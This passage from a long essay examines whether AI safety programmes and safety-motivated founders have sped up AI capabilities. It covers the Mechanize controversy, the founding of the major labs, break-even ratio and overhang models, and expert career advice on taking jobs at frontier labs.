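Mechanize is the usual example of people taking skills from a safety organisation into a capabilities company, though it fits that description less well than Anthropic does. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and announced the start-up in April 2025. According to the announcement, reproduced that month in the critical blog post *You Better Mechanize*, the company would make simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy".

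In one of these simulated workplaces, a model might have to update a spreadsheet, request a missing figure from a colleague and change its plan when the answer arrives late. The environment scores the result for use in reinforcement learning. The founders estimated the market at about $60 trillion a year, the total paid to workers worldwide. Their backers included Jeff Dean of Google, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence the year before.

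Ngo thought the episode showed a general weakness of the safety community. In his view, the community is good at finding things that give people power over AI, such as tests of the most important capabilities, and this leads people to seize them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, was more welcoming of Mechanize because he preferred specialised tools to a race for general superintelligence. Ngo replied that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialised he had ever heard a company pitch. The announcement supports Ngo on this point, since the company promised models that can complete long tasks without clear criteria for success and coordinate with people.

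#### The complaint about safety funding

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had funded Epoch, and Epoch had also sought donations and staff among people worried about AI risk. The basic complaint was that safety donors had paid for research that the founders would now use to speed up AI. One critic publicly called Barnett a sellout and a traitor.

Barnett denied this in an online discussion. He said he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, and that as far as he knew the grant that supported him didn't mention slowing it. Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He also called it absurd to expect employees to follow a past donor's views for the rest of their careers.

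His main accuser then withdrew the claim that the donors had wanted to slow AI, and said they had wanted to understand its progress in order to make it safer. Others moved to claims that Barnett's denial didn't answer:

- An obligation to donors might last for a limited time even if it isn't permanent. One commenter imagined a lawyer who builds a reputation at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company for a much larger salary.
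- The founders' knowledge of AI trends probably helped them decide that the company would be profitable, even if they took no files with them.
- Forecasting groups need staff who disagree about AI risk. They will find it harder to hire such people, or to speak freely with them, if some leave to profit from what they learned.

The last of these is the strongest because it describes a loss of trust that would occur even if nobody broke a promise and Barnett's account is correct in every detail. The critics produced no evidence for the narrower charge of misusing results. One of them noted that the word "meaningful" made Barnett's denial ambiguous, but that doesn't establish that he did anything wrong. Donors had also received the public research they had paid for.

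#### Epoch's position

Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders well, which some readers took as an endorsement. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at Epoch. He said that his staff held a range of views and that he wanted Epoch's work to be useful whatever people believed. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He now supported faster development on balance, though he put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15 per cent and worried about concentrated power.

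A change of view like this creates a problem for donors, because an organisation may have a different outlook by the time it spends their money. Epoch was raising money in early 2023 to cover its work until September 2025. Nobody in the discussion established what Epoch had told its funders, so it is impossible to say whether it owed them anything.

#### Whether the founders had ever been safety researchers

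Besiroglu disputed that he and his co-founders had been part of the safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with the three of them over several years, agreed. He said they discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI or especially in favour of safety. Ngo stood by his criticism because they had benefited from the community, but accepted that they were a less central example than he had thought. Oliver Habryka argued that they had communicated safety priorities, but he quoted Sevilla, who didn't join Mechanize.

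If Besiroglu is right, the founders did not move from a safety role to a capabilities role, judged by their own stated purpose. Their research on trends had been useful both to people who feared rapid progress and to people who wanted it. People disagree about the new company partly because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. The founders expected it no earlier than about 2045, which would leave decades to enjoy the benefits of automation and deal with its risks. Someone who expects it within a few years will see the same product as cutting into the time needed to deal with those risks.

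#### What Mechanize has done since

Mechanize began with environments for software engineering, a much smaller target than the whole economy. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build them. Two people familiar with the matter told TechCrunch that Mechanize had been working with Anthropic, though neither company would comment. If they were right, Anthropic, which was founded to pursue AI safety, was a customer of a company that safety researchers had condemned a few months earlier.

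### Safe Superintelligence, DeepMind and OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, where he co-led the Superalignment team, in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. By April 2025 investors valued the company at about $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive.

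The plan is close to the sealed laboratory that Kidd described as the only way to do safety research without helping capabilities. A company that releases nothing puts less pressure on competitors and teaches them less. But its investors still expect it to eventually build a superintelligence, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the safety work is keeping up with capabilities. Sutskever had directed much of OpenAI's work on scaling, so he brought at least as much knowledge of capabilities as of safety.

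Concern about AI risk played a part in the founding of both older labs. Shane Legg had given talks warning about general AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of work on AI risk, bought a small stake. Legg later set up DeepMind's technical safety team, but he also set up a secretive team that tried to build general AI and that some colleagues called the "danger team". Ngo recalls that by 2018 Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined.

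OpenAI began in 2015 partly out of distrust of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. In an email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Anthropic's founders later reasoned about OpenAI much as Altman had about Google. Each new company made the premise more accurate for the next by adding another developer that nobody else could stop. Ngo says that when people justified their work by saying someone else would do it, they often meant other safety-motivated researchers, who were saying the same about them. He calls this a colossal failure to coordinate.

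### Comparing the cases

| Company | Stated aim | What founders carried over | What they built | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | General AI, with concern about its risks among some founders | Academic research and early warnings about AI | Game-playing agents, AlphaFold, later Gemini | A slower start to well-funded work on general AI |
| OpenAI | General AI that benefits everyone, outside Google's control | Researchers from leading labs and universities | GPT models, ChatGPT | Large language models some months or years later |
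| Anthropic | Safety research at the frontier, and influence on rivals | Experience of GPT-3, scaling laws, RLHF and interpretability | Claude, Constitutional AI, a widely copied safety policy | Founders stay at OpenAI or join another lab, leaving one fewer strong competitor |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence that is safe before anyone sells it | Experience of scaling and of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Nothing on sale by April 2025 | Founders do similar research elsewhere |
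| Mechanize | Automation of all work as soon as possible | Knowledge of AI trends and benchmarks | Training environments, first for software engineering | Labs and other suppliers build similar environments |

The last column is guesswork, and the answer for Anthropic depends heavily on what its founders would have done instead. Defenders usually assume they would have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models without controlling when it released them. Critics usually assume they would have refused to scale language models at all, perhaps from as early as GPT-1. Founding Anthropic looks fairly harmless under the first assumption and very damaging under the second, even if both sides agree about everything the company has done since.

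OpenAI probably made the largest difference to the speed of AI development. Hao found that neither Google nor its competitors put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT showed that people would use the resulting models. She may understate how close others were, since DeepMind trained Gopher in 2020, though with Irving's help.

Mechanize probably made the smallest difference. Denain and Hutcheson's study of job postings shows that frontier labs already hired people to build training environments. Other start-ups also sold these environments. A lab that couldn't buy from Mechanize could have made its own, perhaps a little later and at greater expense.

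## Models of the net effect on safety and capabilities

OpenAI probably sped up AI a great deal and Mechanize very little, but a funder deciding whether to pay for another class of safety fellows has to predict what its members will do. Most will take safety roles, a few will take capabilities roles, and one might found a company. Several people in the field have tried to compare these outcomes by expressing them all in one unit, usually the work of an ordinary researcher.

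### The break-even ratio

Suppose S people work on safety and C people on capabilities. A programme adds x people to safety and y to capabilities, so safety effort grows by x/S and capabilities effort by y/C. If 1 per cent more safety effort does as much good as 1 per cent more capabilities effort does harm, the programme breaks even when:

x/S = y/C, which is the same as x : y = S : C

With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, one recruit adds 0.1 per cent to safety effort, but it takes ten recruits to add 0.1 per cent to capabilities effort, so the break-even ratio is 1 to 10. This is an argument from neglectedness, the idea that an extra person makes more difference in a field that has few people.

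A commenter in the March 2026 discussion of capacity-building used the same hypothetical workforce sizes. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, there would be 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. This is the same test in another form, because the ratio falls whenever x/S is larger than y/C. In this example, safety grows by 50 per cent and capabilities by 5 per cent. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic, and MATS's reported ratio of 8 to 1 is much better.

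A programme whose alumni split 8 to 1 between safety and capabilities might have 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities. They would add 8 per cent to safety effort and 0.1 per cent to capabilities effort. The programme would be harmful on net only if 1 per cent more capabilities effort did over 80 times as much harm as 1 per cent more safety effort did good.

People at MATS have suggested different break-even ratios. Kidd (2023) wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that one more median fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. In March 2026, the MATS commenter who reported the 8 to 1 ratio put the break-even ratio closer to 100, but considered 10 reasonable.

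The commenter didn't explain where the figure of 100 came from. With about 600 people in technical safety, the simple model gives 100 only if there are 60,000 capabilities researchers. Jurowetzki and colleagues traced roughly that many publishing AI researchers, so the figure is defensible if everyone who writes papers about AI counts as a capabilities researcher.

But Kidd himself argued in 2023 that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". This poorly describes a MATS fellow whom a frontier lab has hired to improve its main model, though it may be true of the median researcher. For that fellow, C should include only people doing similar work. If C is the roughly 1,000 researchers at four frontier labs, one safety researcher offsets fewer than two of them.

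A programme with a ratio of 8 to 1 would pass easily, even if safety and capabilities researchers counted equally. For ordinary careers, then, it hardly matters whether the break-even ratio is 1 to 2, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. The choice matters only when a few careers have far larger effects than the rest, or when the simple model leaves out a major factor.

### Calendar time

Models that track only the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers leave out speed. If both workforces double, the ratio stays the same, but very capable AI arrives sooner. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the additional safety researchers can make up for having fewer years to work.

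The post *a note about differential technological development* criticises researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but say that it advances alignment more. In its example, aligning a very capable system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four lines of work that take 25 years each, however many people join in.

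In this model, 40 people would finish the work in 25 years, and 4,000 would take just as long. Suppose dangerous AI is 27 years away, and a programme doubles the safety workforce from 40 to 80 but also brings AI forward by three years. The programme would probably count as a great success under the ratio test, yet the four long lines of work would still be a year from completion when the AI arrived.

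If people could do all the research in parallel, the same programme would be very beneficial, because 80 people working for 24 years provide 1,920 person-years, while 40 people working for 27 years provide 1,080. Whether the programme helps therefore depends on how much safety research has to happen in sequence. The 25-year figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

The sizes of the two fields also change. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, after an influential 2022 memo argued against rapid growth in AI safety, frontier companies grew two- to threefold each year, while grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young safety organisations. If capabilities staff doubled every year and safety staff grew by 25 per cent a year, a break-even ratio of 1 to 10 would become 1 to 41 after three years.

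In the model, each safety researcher would then offset four times as many capabilities hires, because safety had fallen so far behind. That reasoning is sound for one extra person, who makes more difference in a neglected field, but it would be a mistake to read the higher ratio as good news.

### Safety work that advances capabilities

In the simple model, each person also contributes only to safety or only to capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with Kidd's remark that all safety work is capabilities work. To correct for this, let a be how much a typical safety researcher advances capabilities, relative to an ordinary capabilities researcher. The programme's total contribution to capabilities is then y + ax.

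With 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, and assuming one safety researcher offsets the harm from 10 capabilities researchers, the programme does net harm if 10 + 80a is more than 800, where a is the average safety researcher's contribution to capabilities as a multiple of a capabilities researcher's. This means a must be more than about 9.9. The average safety researcher would have to contribute more to capabilities than nine full-time capabilities researchers, which isn't believable.

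However, a few individuals may have done that much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guesses that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. In a field of 10,000 equally productive people, 0.3 per cent is the work of 30. He also guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

A harsher critic in the capacity-building discussion would reclassify much of the field. Some safety methods work on today's models but won't carry over to far more capable ones, and on this view the people developing them are really doing capabilities work. Suppose only a share q of the 80 safety alumni do work that will carry over, and the rest count as capabilities researchers. The programme breaks even when:

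800q = 10 + 80(1 − q), which gives q = 0.10

So the programme still does good if about nine of the 80 are working on something that will last. Someone who thinks most safety research has very little value can still accept the model's conclusion. They would have to reject it if the other 71 also gave developers false confidence, because the formula leaves out that harm.

False confidence matters most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that getting the current model to behave is always one of the main obstacles to releasing it and starting on the next. A developer might, for example, release any model with less than a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If safety researchers reduce a model's risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, the developer will release it, and the public will face a 4 per cent risk that it would not have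 faced without their work.

If a less careful rival would have released a similar model at 10 per cent risk, and also adopts the improvement, the same research cuts the public's risk by six percentage points. A critic of safety work at labs has to assume that the dangerous model's poor behaviour would have kept it off the market.

### One founder against eighty researchers

Founders are a bigger problem for the model than ordinary capabilities hires. At a break-even ratio of 1 to 10, the 80 safety alumni offset 800 capabilities researchers. Ten alumni already work on capabilities, which leaves a margin of 790. If one more alumnus founds a company that advances capabilities by more than 790 ordinary researchers would, the programme has done net harm.

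| Break-even ratio | Capabilities researchers offset by 80 safety alumni | What one founder must exceed | As a share of 10,000 capabilities researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 80 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 1 to 5 | 400 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 800 | 790 | 7.9% |
| 1 to 100 | 8,000 | 7,990 | 79.9% |

At a ratio of 1 to 100, a founder would have to add 80 per cent of the field's total effort, which probably nobody has ever done. At 1 to 10, the founder would have to add about 8 per cent for as long as the 80 safety alumni keep working.

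Habryka guesses that ChatGPT increased investment by 2 to 5 per cent for a year, and that each extra dollar had three to five times the average effect. Multiplying the two gives 6 to 25 per cent. On these guesses, the founder of a company responsible for something like ChatGPT every year would probably exceed the margin, while someone who starts a small company selling training environments would fall far short of it.

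The calculation treats the founder as solely responsible for the company, which is rarely right. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of two co-founders who would each have given up without the other. The company would not exist if either were missing, so adding up their individual effects counts it twice. Eight people from OpenAI are listed as founders of Anthropic. If a programme had trained one of eight equal founders and took an eighth of the responsibility, the company would have to be worth more than 6,320 researchers for that share to exceed the margin of 790.

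The same adjustment applies to founders on the safety side. By May 2023, three MATS alumni had started alignment teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, according to Kidd. If one of the 80 safety alumni founded an organisation worth 20 safety researchers, the group would count as 99 people instead of 80, and the margin would rise to 980.

A funder also has to decide before anyone knows who will found what, so it should multiply the size of a founder's effect by the chance that a class produces such a founder. If the founder had the effect of 5,000 researchers, the programme would break even at a chance of about 16 per cent. Alumni surveys mostly capture other alumni, who do fairly little harm in the model. They are almost useless for estimating the chance of such a founder, because a sample of 72 people will nearly always contain none.

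### Replaceability

So far this section has counted every hire in full, as though the work would not have happened otherwise. Kidd argues that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The median fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates. MATS also tried to discourage people who merely wanted a way into the industry by paying much less than an industry internship and requiring applicants to know the basics of AI safety.

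If Kidd is right, a programme may even reduce the number of people in capabilities. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 21 per cent of fellows said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. That share of 90 alumni is about 19 people, but only 10 ended up in capabilities. The comparison is rough, since fellows could choose several answers and not every technology job advances AI. But it shows that y can be negative, in which case the programme adds people to safety and also reduces the number in capabilities.

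That leaves out the skills and contacts that the ten gained. Because of the programme, someone who would have joined a pretraining team anyway may join a better one, a year earlier and with more skill.

Individuals make a similar argument about their own jobs. A researcher who worries about AI may take a capabilities role, assuming the lab would otherwise hire someone equally good who worries less. One forum commenter called this badly mistaken, arguing that few people push the frontier forward and that the best candidate for such a job is often much better than the second best.

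Suppose the best candidate for a job would produce ten units of progress a year. Their decision to join adds only one unit if the runner-up would have produced nine, but six if the runner-up would have produced four. In the second case, the runner-up may still produce those four units at a rival lab.

How much a new researcher adds to a lab depends largely on whether the lab is short of jobs or short of qualified people. If a lab's budget covers only 50 researchers, an extra candidate can only raise the quality of those 50, whereas a lab that hires everyone who meets its standard gains an additional researcher. Rapid growth and very high salaries suggest that frontier labs are closer to the second situation, at least for the strongest candidates. The argument that someone else would fill the job anyway is therefore a fairly good justification for taking a capabilities job if the researcher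 is of average ability, but a poor one if the researcher is exceptional.

People also tend to use the argument that somebody else would have done the work to excuse its harms, but not to discount its benefits. Another commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to credit yourself with good effects that would not have happened without you while assuming that the bad ones would have happened anyway. Habryka recalled that in earlier arguments, people had defended their work on RLHF partly by saying that it might well not happen without them. Anyone who makes that defense can't also excuse the harm by saying that somebody else would have done the work.

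Replacement rates may differ between the two sides, though. With ten times as many researchers to hire from, a lab can probably fill a capabilities post more easily than a safety organisation can fill a safety post. That is a reason to discount capabilities hires more heavily, but anyone who does so has to justify the difference and say how large it is.

Some safety work would get done anyway, because companies want to fix faults that embarrass them or put customers off, and will do so once the faults appear. One commenter on the essay concluded that solving such problems early gains almost nothing, and that safety researchers should work on problems no company yet has a reason to care about. Another replied that the strong form of this argument works only if AI development would pause until each problem was solved. A company can want to fix a problem and still release its next model before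 fixing it.

The reply is convincing, but a weaker version of the point still holds. An alumnus who makes a chatbot more reliable is doing work the company would probably have paid for anyway, so counting that person as a full addition to safety makes x too large.

### Blame and credit for founding the labs

In the capacity-building discussion, one commenter argued that efforts to draw people into AI safety had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter wrote that this work has probably been strongly harmful so far if those companies are counted among its effects, but wasn't sure that they should be.

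The main reply came from a commenter who argued that anyone who defines the costs so broadly has to define the benefits just as broadly. The same movement gave the field a long public record of taking the danger seriously for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people now turn to for advice on what to do about AI. The commenter thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration from all three companies, but still found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative.

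Effects on safety and capabilities should be counted equally broadly, but doing so makes the answer less certain. A narrow account compares a few dozen careers on each side, while a broad one compares the acceleration from three of the most important companies in AI with the value of having a safety movement at all. Nobody can estimate either of these broader quantities to within a factor of ten, so the net effect could easily be positive or negative.

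The result also depends on what one assumes would have happened without the movement. Another participant in the discussion thought that the world would be facing the same risks with less awareness of them, and that the delay would not have provided much useful time. A reader of *What just happened?* similarly argued that if everyone worried about AI had stopped doing anything that might speed it up 15 years ago, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on. The reader thought safety advocates would now be outsiders, with no statements from company heads to support their warnings.

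Critics can choose a more demanding comparison, in which the movement exists but its members refuse to do capabilities work or join the labs. One commenter on the essay thought it implausible that the movement had left alignment worse off, at any given level of capability, than if it had never existed. But they thought the movement might well have done more for alignment by staying out of capabilities work. Another commenter objected to calling that harm, because by the same standard effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) would have harmed animals whenever its members chose to work on something else.

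Both comparisons are legitimate, but whether the movement should have existed is mostly of historical interest. Whether its members should have kept out of the labs is much closer to a funder's choice between supporting programmes that send people to labs and supporting programmes that don't.

The commenter who asked for equal breadth makes nearly this distinction. They expect programmes to do harm if they mainly send people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if they place people where the main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this standard, a fellow on a lab's alignment team might count against a programme, although the fellow counts in its favour in the 8 to 1 ratio.

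For the next class of fellows, the foundings matter mainly as evidence of how often safety-motivated people start such companies. A new lab would also make much less difference now than DeepMind did in 2010, because AI already attracts enormous sums from people with no interest in safety. This would lower the value assigned to a founder in the earlier calculation, perhaps by a lot.

### The overhang argument

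All the models above count faster progress as a harm. According to the overhang argument, early progress does little harm. An overhang is a gap between the AI systems people could build with existing resources and the ones they have built. If developers hold back while computers keep improving, the gap widens, and whoever later puts those resources to use can advance very quickly.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that several effects together cancelled most of the benefit of slowing AI progress. He wrote that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. Slower scaling today would also mean faster scaling later, from a lower level of spending. He preferred a world where the training runs for very powerful AI cost $10 billion to one where they cost $1 billion, because spending has more room to increase suddenly in the second. He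 also expected most of the effective safety work to come when researchers had systems close to posing a real danger.

Ngo objects that work takes time, so people who start earlier get further. Progress also compounds, since better AI attracts money and helps researchers build the next system. He notes that Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, which implies that an early push has effects that grow over time.

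Ngo adds that people who use the overhang argument assume some other shortage will slow progress later, but rarely say which one. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the shortage is always one that safety-minded people have not yet decided to relieve, and they keep taking on new projects. Some have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others are considering a large European AI project.

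One commenter thought Ngo had answered a different argument from the one people make. In this commenter's view, the argument is about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, regardless of when that happens. Governments and alignment researchers can do much more once nearly dangerous models exist, so they want as many months as possible at that stage. Early capabilities work brings the stage forward to a time when there is less computing power, so progress through it is slower.

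A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a useful test model needs 1 unit of computing power and a dangerous model needs 16. The supply is 1 unit in year 0 and doubles every year while companies are selling AI. Developers can build as soon as they have enough computing power or wait three years before starting.

| Choice, and growth in computing power during any wait | Test model | Dangerous model | Years between them |
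|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 |
| Wait, and power still doubles every year | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 |
| Wait, and power doubles every two years | Year 3 | Year 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Wait, and power does not grow | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 |

If computing power grows at the same rate whatever AI developers do, waiting is a bad choice, because researchers lose three years with the test model and the dangerous model still arrives on the same date. If computing power grows only because AI companies buy it, waiting delays the dangerous model by three years, and researchers have just as long to study the test model.

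Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much more researchers can do with the test model than without it. When power doubles every two years during the wait, building at once gives them four years with the model, while waiting gives them three years without it and 2.5 with it. Waiting is therefore worse only if a year with the model is worth more than two years without it. If Christiano is right that most useful work comes late, that condition is easily met, but the argument in the last row still fails.

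The overhang argument therefore depends on the assumptions that computing power would have grown a good deal without AI products and that safety research done before a capable model exists is worth little. The first assumption looks weaker than it did in 2023. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that successful AI products greatly increase the supply of hardware. He also recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which he thought contradicted that argument.

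Ngo has a further objection for people who think AI could soon improve itself rapidly through better software alone. If that happens, a shortage of hardware won't hold it back, and capabilities work that people justified as a way to use up spare hardware will only have brought the danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect this himself, but he says many safety researchers now take the possibility seriously and can't consistently rely on the spare-hardware argument as well.

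Some people who disagree with much of Ngo's essay accept its criticism of the overhang arguments. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's choices, said these arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another reader, who imagined safety advocates as outsiders, had once found the hardware overhang argument extremely convincing, but now doubted that delaying language models and agents by four years would have made later progress much faster.

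### Choosing the inputs

Each of these models gives a clear answer once someone supplies the inputs, but the people supplying them are usually assessing their own work. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet. People can therefore reach any conclusion about its net effect, and will be tempted to decide that their own project is good. MATS's break-even ratio moved from between 5 and 10 to about 100 in three years, which favours MATS. The new number may be right, but the change is a reason to ask to see the calculation behind it.

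Ngo would go further and treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to check as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising their own employer. One reader replied that they saw no great alternative to such reasoning, and that they preferred a community where people earnestly try to work out consequences, and sometimes fool themselves, to one that rules out too many useful plans.

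A milder suggestion in Ngo's essay would suit these models better. He wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to acknowledge when one turns out to be false. A training programme could do this by publishing its values for S and C, along with its estimates of how many alumni would have worked in capabilities anyway and how likely it is to produce the founder of a frontier lab.

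## Expert surveys and career advice on taking jobs at frontier labs

A break-even ratio is little help to someone deciding whether to join a frontier lab, because nobody has measured its inputs. Most people instead ask someone who knows the field. For *Anonymous advice*, which was out by May 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full without their names.

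### What the eleven said

The organisation picked people it considered well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it can show which positions exist but not how common they are. There was no official tally. The one below is rough, and another reader's counts might differ by one or two.

| Position on capabilities roles | Answers | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
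| Often worth taking, on conditions | 5 | One person adds little to capabilities, learns a lot and may influence the lab |
| Depends on the kind of work | 2 | Some safety research needs capabilities work, and only some capabilities work brings dangerous AI closer |
| Avoid by default, with exceptions | 4 | Capabilities are outpacing alignment, and researchers need the time |

One supporter of taking lab jobs noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by about a six-thousandth. If progress rises in proportion, a year of that person's work speeds up AI by about an hour and a half, which a later career in safety could easily outweigh. An opponent replied, in effect, that a few top researchers account for much of the progress. Someone 30 times as productive as the average NeurIPS author would speed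 up AI by nearly two days a year, and labs most want to hire such people.

Another opponent imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without a very capable AI system to study, or 10 years with one. If humanity survives for only 5 years after building such a system, researchers can solve half the problem in that time. They would have to solve the other half beforehand, which would take 10 years at the slower rate. Anyone who helps build the system sooner leaves less time for that earlier work.

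The respondents gave more useful advice about particular jobs than about the general question. One who favoured junior technical jobs at labs warned against raising money for a lab or promoting its results, because this work speeds up AI and teaches little that helps safety. Another advised against making the training of large models more efficient unless the work had a clear alignment benefit or careful safeguards, but told students not to worry about their projects. A third, who thought nobody had a plan for surviving very capable AI, recommended companies that stay behind the frontier and publish nothing.

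One respondent thought it acceptable for someone to take a capabilities job at a major lab if that person improved trust between labs. The respondent suggested a standard of lowering by 1 per cent one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it, a change nobody could measure. The respondent's more practical rule was that people who can't judge whether they are building trust should stay out of capabilities research.

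Several experts worried about how working at a frontier lab changes people. One said they would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk from AI was overblown without ever hearing an argument they would have accepted when they joined. Someone who takes a capabilities job as training for safety work could end up staying in capabilities permanently in this way.

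### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours used the survey in a career review that it published in June 2023 and substantially rewrote in August 2024. The first version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, is still on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the newer one is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

| | June 2023 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two surveys | Three surveys |
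| Capabilities roles | Advancing capabilities is probably harmful overall, but many roles, especially junior ones, are not | The vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company and speed up AI |
| Roles to avoid unless the company seems a force for good | Efficient training of large models, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | Those, plus other research on stronger models, product, design, sales, human resources and operations |
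| Changing the company from within | One of three main advantages | A bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
| OpenAI | Seems reasonably inclined towards safety, like Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Events cast doubt on whether its leaders would reliably put safety first |

Both versions conclude overall that "it's complicated", and both recommend safety research, policy and security jobs for people who suit them. The newer review is much stricter about other jobs. It cites the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 and the 2024 resignations from the Superalignment team, and it rejects the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. It gives no figures from the two later surveys, so readers can't tell how far expert opinion moved.

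Parts of the current review are out of date. It says that work after pretraining is generally less likely than scaling up models to bring very powerful AI closer. But the review was rewritten a month before OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. Safety researchers' skills carry over to post-training more easily than to pretraining, so the claim applies to the moves they are most likely to make. The review also says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy influenced rival companies, but does not mention that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026.

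In its 2026 page *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people who already work at frontier labs that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its three examples come from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are people who left and then used what they had learned. Jade Leung joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she is now chief technology officer, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

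### The FAR.AI interviews

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for the research non-profit FAR.AI asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's strategy, including its biggest mistakes. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, because they were bringing very capable AI closer and fuelling a race. Three said the safety community was too cosy with these companies.

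Daniel Filan, one of the experts, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. But he also thought safety needed some people inside AI companies and critics outside, and found it hard to say which approach works better. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT got policymakers interested in AI.

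Five out of 17 is a minimum, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, and the other twelve did not necessarily approve of the companies. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that is very pessimistic about AI, which probably lowered the total. The interviews record what some senior people thought around the time of GPT-4, when Anthropic was a much smaller company.

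### Whether safety jobs at labs do good

The 80,000 Hours review treats safety jobs as the good option. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, which appeared by early 2024, argues that even safety jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do harm. Ellen thinks that safety methods can't catch up with the growing complexity of the models, and that these methods help companies sell their systems. Ellen also thinks that visible safety teams help labs recruit idealistic staff and win over politicians. Managers can also move safety researchers to work they never agreed to do.

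Other opponents advise against every job at a frontier lab. They expect the lab's incentives to favour safety work that helps the next model ship, and to discourage work that might show the company should stop. They don't expect most safety researchers to be ordered onto a pretraining team, but they think someone can keep a role whose title and stated purpose are safety for years while mostly serving the company's main goal.

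There is little evidence that labs directly pressure people away from safety work. Ellen had heard that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini, but this was third-hand and she could not confirm it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles apply for other roles instead. Indirect pressure would be harder to detect, because researchers might sincerely choose the projects that managers like.

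Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out Claude's character, has answered many of these objections. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also argues that this needn't settle whether to work there, since a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. That is a fair reply to anyone who judges every job by its employer, but it doesn't address the claim that the institution changes which work gets done.

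#### Access to models and computing power

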